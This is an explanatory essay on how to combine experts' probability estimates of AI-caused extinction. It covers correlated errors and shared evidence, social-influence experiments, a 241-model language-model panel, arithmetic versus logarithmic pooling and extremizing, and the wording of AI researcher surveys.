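Forecasters can give widely different answers without being independent. If one forecaster always answers 20 points higher than another, their answers differ a lot, but their errors rise and fall together. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, a study of 15 language models, Douven (2026) therefore counts a crowd's errors as diverse only if they are weakly correlated, however far apart the estimates are.

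### Separate errors and separate evidence

Experts can also share evidence, which is different from sharing errors. Two doctors who read the same X-ray have the same evidence, even if they make different mistakes reading it. Averaging their conclusions cancels some of the mistakes, but it can't reveal more than the X-ray shows. If one doctor reads the X-ray and the other reads a blood test, together they know more than either does alone, and the average of their probabilities may understate the strength of their combined evidence.

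Suppose a minister asks ten advisers how likely a bank is to fail, and each says 70%. If all ten have read only the same audit, the combined estimate should stay at 70%. Their agreement makes it less likely that they misread the audit, but it gives the minister no further evidence about the bank.

Now suppose that all ten advisers initially thought failure was 50% likely, and that each then examined something different, such as the bank's loans, its deposits or its largest customers. Suppose too that their findings are independent, meaning that once we know whether the bank will fail, one adviser's finding gives no clue to another's. Each adviser moved from even odds to a probability of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, so each finding multiplied the odds by 7/3. Together the ten findings multiply the odds by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, which makes the probability of failure about 99.98%.

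The advisers' average is 70% in both cases. The right answer also depends on where they started. If O is the starting odds and o₁ to oₙ are the odds that n advisers give after seeing separate evidence, the combined odds are

O × (o₁/O) × (o₂/O) × … × (oₙ/O).

If the advisers had started at 70%, their findings did not change their estimates, and the combined probability of failure is still 70%. If they had started at 90%, each found a reason to think the bank safer than they first thought, and the combined probability is about 1 in 81,000.

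The same calculation can give almost any probability of extinction. Suppose ten experts with entirely separate evidence each put the chance of extinction from AI at 10%. If they started at 50%, the combined chance is about 1 in 3.5 billion. If they started at 1%, it is more than 99.9999%. Hardly anyone would believe either figure, because the experts' evidence must overlap a great deal. But an analyst who wants to allow for the part that doesn't overlap has to choose a starting point, and people who disagree about extinction often disagree about what it should be. Extremizing, which pushes a pooled probability away from 50%, is a milder adjustment of the same kind.

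The experts' probabilities don't show how much of their evidence overlaps. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) imagine a basket that holds one fair coin and one coin with two heads. Someone picks a coin at random and two forecasters each see it land heads once, so each puts the chance that it has two heads at 2/3. The pooled answer should be 2/3 if they saw the same toss and 4/5 if they saw different tosses. A person who knows only that both said 2/3 can't tell which answer is right.

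Sometimes experts' evidence answers a question only when combined. Suppose two people each look at a different coin after a toss, and the question is whether the coins match. Each person says 50%, although together they have enough information to know the answer. In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) consider every possible relation between two experts' evidence and conclude that no pooling rule does better in the worst case than always answering 50%. In that worst case, the pooled forecast's expected squared error is 0.25 higher than that of someone who has all the evidence and knows how it fits together. If the pooler can assume that the two experts' evidence is separate, in the same sense as the advisers' findings, one rule reduces this gap to at most about 0.026. Worst cases like the matching coins are contrived, but the comparison shows how much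 a pooler gains from knowing where the experts' evidence came from.

### When experts see each other's answers

Forecasters may begin with independent opinions and lose that independence when they see what others think. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this on 144 students in Zurich, in twelve groups of twelve. Each group answered six factual questions five times each, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and earned money for answers close to the truth, so they had no reason to agree just to please others.

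Between rounds, students saw none of the others' answers for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and everyone's individual answers for the last two. The questions assigned to each condition varied from group to group. When students saw the average or the individual answers, the spread of their estimates fell sharply, but the error of the group's pooled estimate did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an observer working outwards from the middle had to go about one person further on each side to find two estimates with the truth between them. The students nevertheless became more confident.

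The students' own estimates became more accurate on average after they saw other people's answers. By the identity for squared errors, this must happen if the variance falls and the error of the group's average stays the same, and a later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed it. The students' new confidence was therefore partly justified, but an outsider would have been wrong to take their agreement as a sign that the group's estimate had improved.

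Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, got a more encouraging result from a larger experiment. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a plate of food. Most participants were in networks of 40 people. Twice, they saw the average answer of the people they were linked to and could then revise their own. Everyone had the same number of links in thirteen networks, while in another thirteen one randomly chosen person had far more links than anyone else. Eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

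In the equal networks, the spread of answers fell by 43%, but this time the pooled estimates improved. Becker (2018) reports in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that the median's error fell by 12% and the mean's by 10%. Neither changed significantly in the control groups. In the networks with a central person, the spread fell just as much, but the pooled estimates did not reliably improve. They improved when the central person's first answer pulled the others towards the truth and worsened when it pulled them away.

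The equal networks improved mainly because people whose first answers were more accurate changed them less. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 100, 140 and 180, averaging 140. If everyone moves halfway to the average, it stays at 140. But if the first person moves only a quarter of the way and the third moves three quarters, the guesses become 110, 140 and 150, and the average falls to about 133.

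The Zurich groups did not show the same benefit, which Becker attributes to the experiment being too small to detect an improvement of the expected size. The type of question probably mattered too. The Zurich students' first guesses about the number of murders averaged 838, when the true number was 198, because a few people guessed far too high. Seven of the thirteen trials in the later experiment asked for percentages, which rule out such extreme guesses.

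Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including these two. When a few first guesses were extremely high, groups tended to do better if some members had more influence than others. Without such extremes, equal influence worked better. A few wild guesses can badly distort an average that counts everyone equally, but if the most influential member is chosen at random, that person is unlikely to have made one of them.

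It is doubtful that experts on extinction would benefit as the equal networks did. The people who were right about the sweets seem to have sensed it and kept their answers, but LeCun and Yampolskiy both keep theirs while disagreeing with each other. Experts on AI also have unequal influence. Far more people hear Hinton's opinion than an ordinary researcher's, and he was not given that influence at random. Almaatouq and colleagues treat free discussion as a network in which some people have extra influence, and the Delphi method as closer to equal influence. Exchanging anonymous answers may therefore keep a panel from following its most famous member, but it will make the panel more accurate only if the better-informed members change their answers less than the others do.

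Discussion among language models seems to help even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič had copies of the same model read each other's answers and revise their own over three rounds. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the copies' shared error hardly changed. Models that revised their answers without seeing any others improved just as much. One would expect this if the copies all have the same information.

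### Do 241 language models agree because they are right?

On 6 November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk asked a panel of language models for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question came word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models had no access to the web, and Kauk asked each one five times at every level of reasoning it offered. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analysed answers from 241 models made by 33 developers.

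| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

If the 241 models were independent judges without a shared bias, the margin of error on their average would be about 0.6 percentage points. But if their errors are as closely correlated as Fortuna and Bertalanič found between different models on numerical questions, the 241 models count as about 1.7 independent opinions. The true correlation on this question could be higher or lower, and we can't tell which from how close the answers are.

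Agreement among the models is evidence for 10% only to the extent that they would be less likely to agree on it if it were wrong. Developers train their models on much of the same text, including published estimates of this risk. If the models' answer came from that text, they would agree whether or not the text was right. Their agreement would then add nothing to the text, just as a hundred copies of a newspaper are no better evidence than one. The text may well contain useful information about AI risk, but a reader should count it only once.

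Some of Kauk's results fit this explanation. About 18% of the models' written explanations mentioned sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters, and others may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates, which makes more sense if they were recalling a figure than if they were working one out. The spread of estimates was also smaller among newer models (3.4 points) than among older ones (5.5). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern on questions with known answers, where more accurate models tend to make more of the same mistakes.

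Kauk does not regard the AI models' answers as independent judgements, because they plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the choices developers make when training models to behave as intended. People who consult AI systems may therefore get the false impression that humans have reached a consensus on AI risk.

Kauk also found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, a pattern that simple averaging does not explain. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. The more capable models might have information about what AI can do that weaker ones lack, or they might just have absorbed more of the writing on AI risk. Kauk leaves this open and suggests testing it by training models on text without the published estimates and checking whether they still give 10%.

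### Common sources among human experts

Estimates can differ widely without their errors being independent. The researchers in Kauk's comparison gave answers from 0% to 70% even after the most extreme tenth were left out, so they can't all have copied one number. But a researcher who says 2% and one who says 40% may both rely on the same forecast of how fast AI will improve, and if AI improves more slowly than that, both answers will be too high.

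Some experts' public statements are not independent. When Hinton said that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, Hubinger's figure was already in the news, and Hinton seems to have been commenting on it. If so, they gave a single estimate, which Hubinger proposed and Hinton found acceptable. Counting it once instead of twice raises the average of Hubinger's, Hinton's and Turner's estimates from about 18% to about 22%. Hinton's agreement is still some evidence for the figure, because he could have called it absurd, but it is weaker evidence than an estimate he had made before hearing Hubinger's.

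Language models could become another common source. If many experts ask a model about AI risk before they answer a survey, the models' 10% may influence their answers. Spiro looked for this kind of influence on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the answers that language models later gave, but no more than one would expect if people and models were both getting closer to the truth. The test was too small to detect a modest influence, and it compared forecasts from just before the release with forecasts from about three months after it, when far fewer people used language models than now.

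Spiro also found signs of influence in the opposite direction, from humans to models. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters and language models tended to overestimate the same kinds of events, especially in technology. The comparison covers only five subject areas, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that models learned some of their errors from human writing. If so, a model that agrees with an expert is not an independent check on that expert.

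Measuring the correlation between experts' errors normally requires knowing the outcomes of their forecasts. Seed questions like Cooke's are one substitute. If two experts both estimate too high on the same questions about AI progress and both too low on others, they may well err together on extinction too. The method needs many questions, because with only ten, a true correlation of 0.3 between two experts could easily appear as anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. It also assumes that experts who make the same mistakes about next year's AI systems will make the same mistakes about extinction.

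Organisers can also ask experts which sources they relied on. Suppose two experts each use ten equally important sources, three of which they share, and each source has its own independent error. The correlation between the experts' errors is then 0.3. Real sources don't matter equally, and people don't always know what influenced them, but even a rough list would show whether a panel of fifty had relied on the same few essays. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey of research on AI forecasters, recommends that developers report how much the evidence used by different AI forecasters overlaps. It also describes an experiment in which giving each forecaster separate evidence prevented herding.

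Another approach is to ask people to judge the correlation directly. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, found that such direct judgements varied less than correlations derived from other kinds of questions, and that training helped somewhat. Their participants judged how two quantities vary together, though, and judging how two experts err together is probably harder. Experts can also predict what the rest of the panel will say. Chen and colleagues describe research that uses these predictions to improve pooled answers without waiting for an outcome. If most members of a panel can predict the others' answers closely, they probably know the same arguments. But a mistake that everyone makes will not show up in their predictions, because they all expect the others to make it too.

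An experiment could measure the influence of a single source more directly. Before asking for estimates, organisers could show a randomly chosen half of the panel a published estimate of 1% and the other half one of 10%. If the first half then averaged 4% and the second half 8%, the choice of published estimate would account for the difference of 4 percentage points. The organisers could measure this effect without knowing whether extinction eventually occurs. They would have to repeat the experiment for every source they suspected, and it would work poorly for an argument that the whole panel had already read.

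## How the choice of average changes the answer

Even if the organisers of a panel know exactly which sources their experts share, they still need a formula for combining the experts' probabilities into one number. Most formulas give similar results when the probabilities are close together. When they range from one in a million to even odds, the choice of formula can affect the result more than any single expert's answer does.

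Take five experts who put the probability of some disaster at 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, is the ordinary average,

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.

The mean for this panel is 12.2%, and the expert who said 50% accounts for 10 of those 12.2 percentage points. If the three lowest experts had all said zero, the mean would still be 12%.

The median is 1%, and it would stay there if the highest answer rose to 99% or the lowest fell to zero.

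The geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pool, averages the experts' log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of their odds:

L = (1/n) × Σ ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)].

The five experts' log-odds are −13.82, −6.91, −4.60, −2.20 and 0, and their mean, L, is −5.50. The formula e^L/(1 + e^L) converts this mean back into a probability of 0.41%, or odds of about 1 to 245.

Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from some starting point. If L₀ is the log-odds of the starting point and d is a number above 1, the new log-odds are

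L₀ + d × (L − L₀).

Forecasters usually start from 50%, where L₀ is zero, so they multiply the pooled log-odds by d, which is the same as raising the pooled odds to the power d. With d = 2.5, the panel's log-odds fall from −5.50 to −13.76, and the pooled probability falls to about one in a million, about as low as the lowest answer on the panel.

| Rule | Pooled probability | If the lowest expert says zero |
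|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.41% | 0 |
| The same, extremized from 50% with exponent 2.5 | about 0.0001% | 0 |

A single answer of exactly zero makes the logarithmic pool zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no other answer can offset it. Some people do answer zero when asked about extinction, so an analyst who uses this pool has to guess what positive probability they meant and substitute it. Replacing the zero with 1% gives a pooled estimate of 2.5%, while replacing it with one in a billion gives 0.1%, a 25-fold difference.

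### Adding up and updating

Suppose two experts agree that humanity has a 10.1% chance of extinction this century. One gives 10% to AI and 0.1% to all other causes, and the other gives 0.1% to AI and 10% to all other causes. The arithmetic mean is 5.05% for each, and the two figures add up to 10.1%. The logarithmic pool gives about 1% for AI and 1% for other causes, which add up to about 2%, but it gives 10.1% for extinction from any cause because both experts gave that figure.

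*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this objection with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log-odds gives every outcome 32.5%, so the total falls short of 100%. Taking the median gives every outcome 25%, so the total falls further short, at 75%.

An analyst can scale up the logarithmic pool's figures until they add to 100%, but the answer to one question then depends on which other questions people asked. In the extinction example, pooling all three possibilities (AI, other causes and survival) gives a total chance of extinction of 2.2%, although both experts said 10.1%.

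That lower total may be correct. Neyman and Roughgarden give a similar example in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*. One expert nearly rules out the first of three outcomes, another nearly rules out the second, and each divides the remaining probability equally between the other two. If both experts have strong evidence against the outcome they nearly rule out, the third outcome is very likely. The logarithmic pool gives it about 95%, while the arithmetic mean gives it only 50%. By the same reasoning, total extinction risk should fall if one expert has shown that AI is safe and the other has shown that everything else is, but not if each has merely overlooked the danger the other sees.

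The logarithmic pool has the advantage of giving the same answer whether experts update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled. Suppose two experts put the chance of a disaster at 10% and 50%, and then see a warning sign that is four times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not. Each multiplies their odds by four, which raises their probabilities to 31% and 80%. The logarithmic pool of their original estimates is 25%. Multiplying its odds by four gives 57%, and so does pooling their new estimates. The order matters with the arithmetic mean, because updating the original mean of 30% gives 63%, but averaging the new estimates gives 55%.

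People who prefer the arithmetic mean can reply that the news is also evidence about which expert to trust. Suppose the warning sign appears 80% of the time before a disaster and 20% of the time otherwise. The expert who said 50% gave the sign a 50% chance of appearing, and the other gave it 26%. If the analyst weighted them equally before the sign appeared, the weights should now be about 66% and 34%. With those weights, the average of the experts' updated estimates is 63%, the same result as updating their original average directly. The logarithmic pool keeps the weights equal, so it doesn't account for this evidence about the experts.

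No reasonable rule with fixed weights passes both tests. Suppose an event's pooled probability depends only on the probabilities the experts give that event, and is zero if they all give it zero. With three or more possible outcomes, the pooled probabilities will then always add up only if the rule is a weighted arithmetic mean. But a weighted arithmetic mean passes the updating test only if one expert has all the weight, which means ignoring the others.

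The choice also depends on how one scores forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden explain that every scoring rule that rewards honesty has a matching pool, which guarantees the largest improvement over trusting an expert picked at random. The arithmetic mean matches the Brier score, and the logarithmic pool matches the logarithmic score. With experts at 10% and 50%, a random pick has an expected logarithmic score of −1.50 if the event happens and −0.40 if it does not. The logarithmic pool gives 25%, which improves both scores by 0.11. On the Brier score, where lower is better, 25% does worse than a random pick if the event happens (0.56 against 0.53). Someone who cares about the difference between a 1% risk and a 0.01% risk has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score, and therefore the logarithmic pool.

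### Why averages can be too timid

Averaging forecasts that are each well calibrated can produce a miscalibrated forecast. In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) imagine two weather forecasters whose probabilities each perfectly match how often it rains.

| Days | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Arithmetic mean | Actual share of rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
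| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The second forecaster says 2/3 only in the first third, so it must rain on two thirds of those days. The first forecaster says 1/3 throughout the first two thirds, so it must rain on one third of those days. The rain in the first third already accounts for that total, so it never rains in the middle third, when both forecasters say 1/3.

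The arithmetic mean is too low on the wetter days and too high on the dry ones. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not decisive enough. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) traces a version of the result for yes-or-no events to Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera in 1995. Ranjan and Gneiting propose adjusting the average with a curve fitted to past outcomes, but there are no past outcomes to use for extinction.

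The logarithmic pool gives the same answers as the arithmetic mean in the weather example. No kind of average can go below 1/3 when both forecasters say 1/3.

Satopää and colleagues attribute the problem to differences in the forecasters' evidence. Like the advisers who each examined a different part of the bank, each forecaster has only some of the information and keeps their estimate closer to the middle to allow for what they haven't seen. Averaging the estimates preserves that caution, so how far an analyst should extremize the average depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

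Knowing exactly how the experts' information overlaps can give a much better answer than any standard formula. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, consider two calibrated experts judging three equally common types of case, which could be types of patient. The first expert can't tell types one and two apart and gives both a 30% chance of having a disease, but gives type three 70%. The second gives type one 10%, but can't tell types two and three apart and gives both 60%. Because the experts are calibrated, the true rates must be 10% for type one, which the second expert judges separately, and 70% for type three, which the first judges separately. Types one and two average 30%, so type two must be 50%. The arithmetic mean of the two experts' estimates would be 20%, 45% and 65% for the three types.

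The correct answer for type one is the second expert's, and for type three the first expert's. To work this out, an analyst has to know which cases each expert lumps together and how common each type is. Tang and Zhang prove that, even with that knowledge, the general problem is computationally intractable if the combined forecaster must always give the same answer to the same type of case. It becomes tractable if the combined forecaster may choose between answers at random.

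Guo and colleagues show that a decision maker can learn to use such patterns without seeing the outcomes. This would be useful for extinction, where the outcome will come too late to help, but only with a long series of forecasts from experts who are known to be calibrated. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that calibration without outcomes.

The assumption that experts are calibrated also matters for extremizing. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, describes how an average becomes less confident as its members disagree more. But if the members are overconfident and give similar estimates, their average may be overconfident too, and extremizing would make it more so. Most of the experts whom Cooke and his colleagues tested with seed questions were poorly calibrated, so analysts can't assume that an extinction panel is underconfident.

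### Tests on real questions

Neyman and Roughgarden cite two tests in which the logarithmic pool did well. In 2014 Satopää, Tetlock and four colleagues compared several rules on 69 geopolitical questions, using forecasts from about 1,300 people. The logarithmic pool had better Brier scores than the arithmetic mean and the median, and an extremized version did best. Its best exponent was between about 1.2 and 3.9.

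Jaime Sevilla, who recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, compared the rules in 2021 on 899 Metaculus questions with known answers. The scores below weight recent forecasts more heavily than older ones, and scores nearer zero are better.

| Rule | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | −0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | −0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | −0.370 |
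| Arithmetic mean, extremized from 50% (exponent 1.60) | 0.112 | −0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized from 50% (exponent 1.55) | 0.111 | −0.350 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized from 36% (exponent about 1.7) | 0.106 | −0.340 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean, but the two performed almost equally after extremizing. Much of the geometric mean's advantage may therefore come from giving answers further from 50%, which helps when a crowd is too cautious. Giving recent forecasts extra weight mattered more than the choice between the two averages. Without that weighting, the geometric mean's Brier score was 0.130, worse than the weighted arithmetic mean's.

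The extremized scores also benefit from hindsight. Sevilla chose the exponents of 1.55 and 1.60 because they worked well on these questions, and 36% is the share of the same questions that ended in "yes". In a related test on about 850 Metaculus questions, an exponent of 2.5 worsened the logarithmic score from −0.371 to −0.387. The right exponent can also change over time. Metaculus forecasters were markedly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so an exponent that suited the earlier questions would have made later forecasts too extreme.

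These results may not carry over to extinction. The Metaculus analysis covered only forecasts between 1% and 99%, so forecasters could not give probabilities such as 0.1% or one in a million. The rules also usually give similar results on ordinary questions. If all the answers lie between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic mean and the logarithmic pool usually differ by less than three percentage points, whereas for the panel of five they differ by a factor of 30.

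A test on rare events would need far more questions. If 899 events each had a 0.41% chance, about four of them would happen. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, probably none would, and the result would look the same if the true chance were one in a billion.

### Where extremizing should start

Forecasters in the geopolitical tournament had a reason to extremize from 50%, because the organisers deliberately chose questions with uncertain answers. Rare events need a different starting point. If people would have given an event a 0.1% chance before looking at any evidence, and experts who have studied it say 1%, the experts' evidence has made the event look more likely. Extremizing from 50% would still push the estimate towards zero.

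In the weather example, extremizing from 50% leaves an average forecast of 1/2 unchanged. Extremizing from 44%, the share of all days on which it rains, moves an average of 1/2 up and 1/3 down. Both moves bring the forecast closer to the truth.

For the panel of five, the answer can depend almost entirely on the starting point. Every calculation in the table uses the panel's logarithmic pool of 0.41% and an exponent of 2.5.

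| Starting point | Extremized probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.41% | 0.41% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.01% | 51% |

A smaller exponent narrows this range but doesn't remove the problem. One theoretical argument supports an exponent of about 1.5 for five experts, if each additional expert adds less new information than the one before. With a starting point of 50%, that exponent would lower the panel's answer to 0.02%. But the argument starts from the probability the experts would have given before seeing their separate evidence, which may not be 50%.

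Analysts could try to measure the starting point by asking well-calibrated generalists who have not studied the subject. Comparing their estimates with the experts' would then show how far specialist evidence shifts people's estimates, and in which direction. This might work for a question about next year's elections, but for extinction nobody can check whether the generalists are well calibrated either, and some will already have heard the experts' figures.

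The starting point also affects the case for the logarithmic pool without extremizing. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* defended that pool with a simulation in which an event's probability starts at 50% and drifts at random. Each expert sees the probability at one random moment. Experts who look later know more, and their answers are on average closer to 0 or 100%. Averaging log-odds gives these answers more influence, and it did better than averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings.

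Answers near zero don't always reflect more knowledge. The essay uses the example of two experts forecasting the next twenty tosses of a coin. One thinks every sequence is equally likely, so each has a chance of about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert claims remarkable knowledge, though 10% is the less extreme number. The logarithmic pool would give that sequence a chance of about 0.03%, and the arithmetic mean would give it 5%. An expert who gives extinction a 10% chance may likewise have strong evidence or be badly mistaken, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

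### Choosing an average for a decision

The dispute matters most when someone has to act on the estimate. Suppose two experts put the chance of a disaster at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.04%. A safeguard that costs £3 billion and prevents a loss of £100 billion is worth buying only if the chance is above 3%, so it is worth buying under the arithmetic mean but not under the geometric mean of odds.

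Supporters of the arithmetic mean say that an official who thinks one expert is right, but can't tell which, should buy the safeguard. If the first expert is right, the expected loss is 10 billion pounds, and if the second is right, it is 100 million. Giving each possibility an even chance makes the expected loss 5.05 billion, the same as the arithmetic mean implies. If the second expert lowers the estimate to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the logarithmic pool falls to about 0.001%, which makes the expected loss only about 1 million pounds. If the second expert says zero, the logarithmic pool implies that no safeguard is worth buying, however large the loss and however high the first expert's estimate.

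Defenders of the logarithmic pool reply that a careful expert would say one in a billion only with overwhelming evidence, and that averaging probabilities discards that evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden make this point about calibrated experts, whose extreme forecasts reflect strong evidence. But scientists sometimes calculate a tiny probability from a model and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. In such cases the arithmetic mean is safer, because one overconfidently low estimate can't outweigh all the others.

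An overconfident pessimist can distort the arithmetic mean just as badly. In a reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a reader imagines ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket will win. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket seem well worth buying. The logarithmic pool is about 1 in 20 million, much closer to the truth.

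Another reader gave an example in which the same ten numbers require the opposite choice, so no formula that uses only those numbers can be right in both cases. The question is whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people estimate the odds from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10.

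Sevilla accepts part of the case for the arithmetic mean and recommends it when the estimates rest on mutually exclusive assumptions, such as two rival accounts of how someone will build advanced AI. He prefers the geometric mean of odds when each expert has already weighed the competing arguments. Experts on extinction fit neither description neatly, because many have heard the opposing arguments but their answers still seem to depend on assumptions that cannot all be true.

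Another suggestion is to average the quantity that matters for the decision. Suppose 10% and 0.1% are two experts' estimates of the yearly chance that an institution will fail, and someone wants to know how long it will last. The first expert's figure implies an expected life of 10 years and the second's implies 1,000 years, so the average is 505 years. Pooling the probabilities first and then converting the result to years gives about 20 years with the arithmetic mean and 96 with the logarithmic pool. If the question is whether the institution will survive next year, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, 5.05%, is the better guide.

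The two answers are consistent because the official learns something each year. If the institution survives for ten years, the pessimistic expert looks less credible. If the official trusted both experts equally at the start, the pessimist's weight falls from 50% to about 26%, and the chance of failure in the following year falls from 5.05% to 2.7%. An official who kept only the pooled 5.05% could not make this adjustment, because it depends on both original estimates.

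### How one survey gave both 1.6% and 17%

The choice of average largely explains an unusually low estimate of AI risk from a 2022 essay contest. The entrant estimated how likely an out-of-control AI would be to disempower humanity permanently, assuming someone builds AI with human-level general abilities. In a survey, 42 readers of websites that discuss AI risk gave probabilities for a series of necessary steps. Multiplying the average probability for each step gave 18.7%.

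The entrant then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times. The 5,000 results had a geometric mean of odds of 1.6%. More than half of them were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher.

A single low answer greatly reduces the result of multiplying probabilities. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise it. The entrant argued that people overlook this effect, and that the spread of the results matters more than the 1.6%. On this view, society probably faces either a low risk or a very high one, and finding out which would be more useful than refining the average.

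Critics accepted that the spread was informative but objected to using 1.6% as the overall probability. About 7.6% of the results were above 35%. If each result is treated as a possible level of risk, those results alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results was about 9.6%, which is the overall probability if one result is correct and nobody knows which.

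They also objected to mixing different people's answers. Suppose one person gives each of six steps 10% and another gives each 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks each step's answer from either person at random, the average total is 2.6%, because nearly every combination includes a low answer. Mixing assumes that someone who is pessimistic about one step is no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. In the survey, keeping each person's answers together raised the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to about 2.3%, and the arithmetic mean from 9.6% to about 17%.

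The lowest answers also strongly influenced the result. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers for each step raised the geometric mean of odds to about 7%. The entrant had already changed answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, since the formula can't handle certainty. As a result, an answer of 99.9% counted as more certain than an answer of 100%.

Another objection is that a disaster may have several possible routes, so it can be more likely than a single list of six required steps suggests. If there were three independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the total risk would be about 14%. A survey that covered only one of them would miss most of that risk, whichever average the analyst used.

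## What surveys of AI researchers measure

Every pooling formula takes the experts' answers as given. Those answers depend on the wording of the question and on who agreed to reply, and both can matter more than the choice of formula.

Most published figures for AI researchers' views on extinction come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The main question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In the newest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median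 of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round.

The median doubled, but opinion probably changed much less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of respondents say 10% or more. In 2023, between 41% and 51% did so, depending on the wording of the question. In the newest round, 51% did across all wordings. The newest answers were also nearly two years old when AI Impacts published them, so they can't reflect developments in AI in 2025 or 2026.

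### How the survey works

AI Impacts invites every researcher it can reach who has recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. For the newest round, it emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 replies after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less in these venues.

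The 2023 round had 2,778 participants, or 15% of the people whose email addresses worked. AI Impacts first tried the survey on two small groups and offered $50 each to the members of only one. That group had a much higher response rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone the money.

Most participants saw only some of the questions, and a computer randomly chose which version of a question each person got. This makes the survey a set of experiments on wording. If two groups give clearly different answers to two versions of a question, the wording almost certainly caused the difference, because random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike.

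### Four questions about extinction

Participants in the 2023 survey each got one of three questions about extinction. Nearly all also answered a fourth question, which asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| What participants estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
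|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The effect of such machines is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The figures for loss of control are too high compared with those in the first row. If humanity dies out because people could not control AI, then AI advances have caused its extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. The 2022 round had the same pattern, with a median of 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general.

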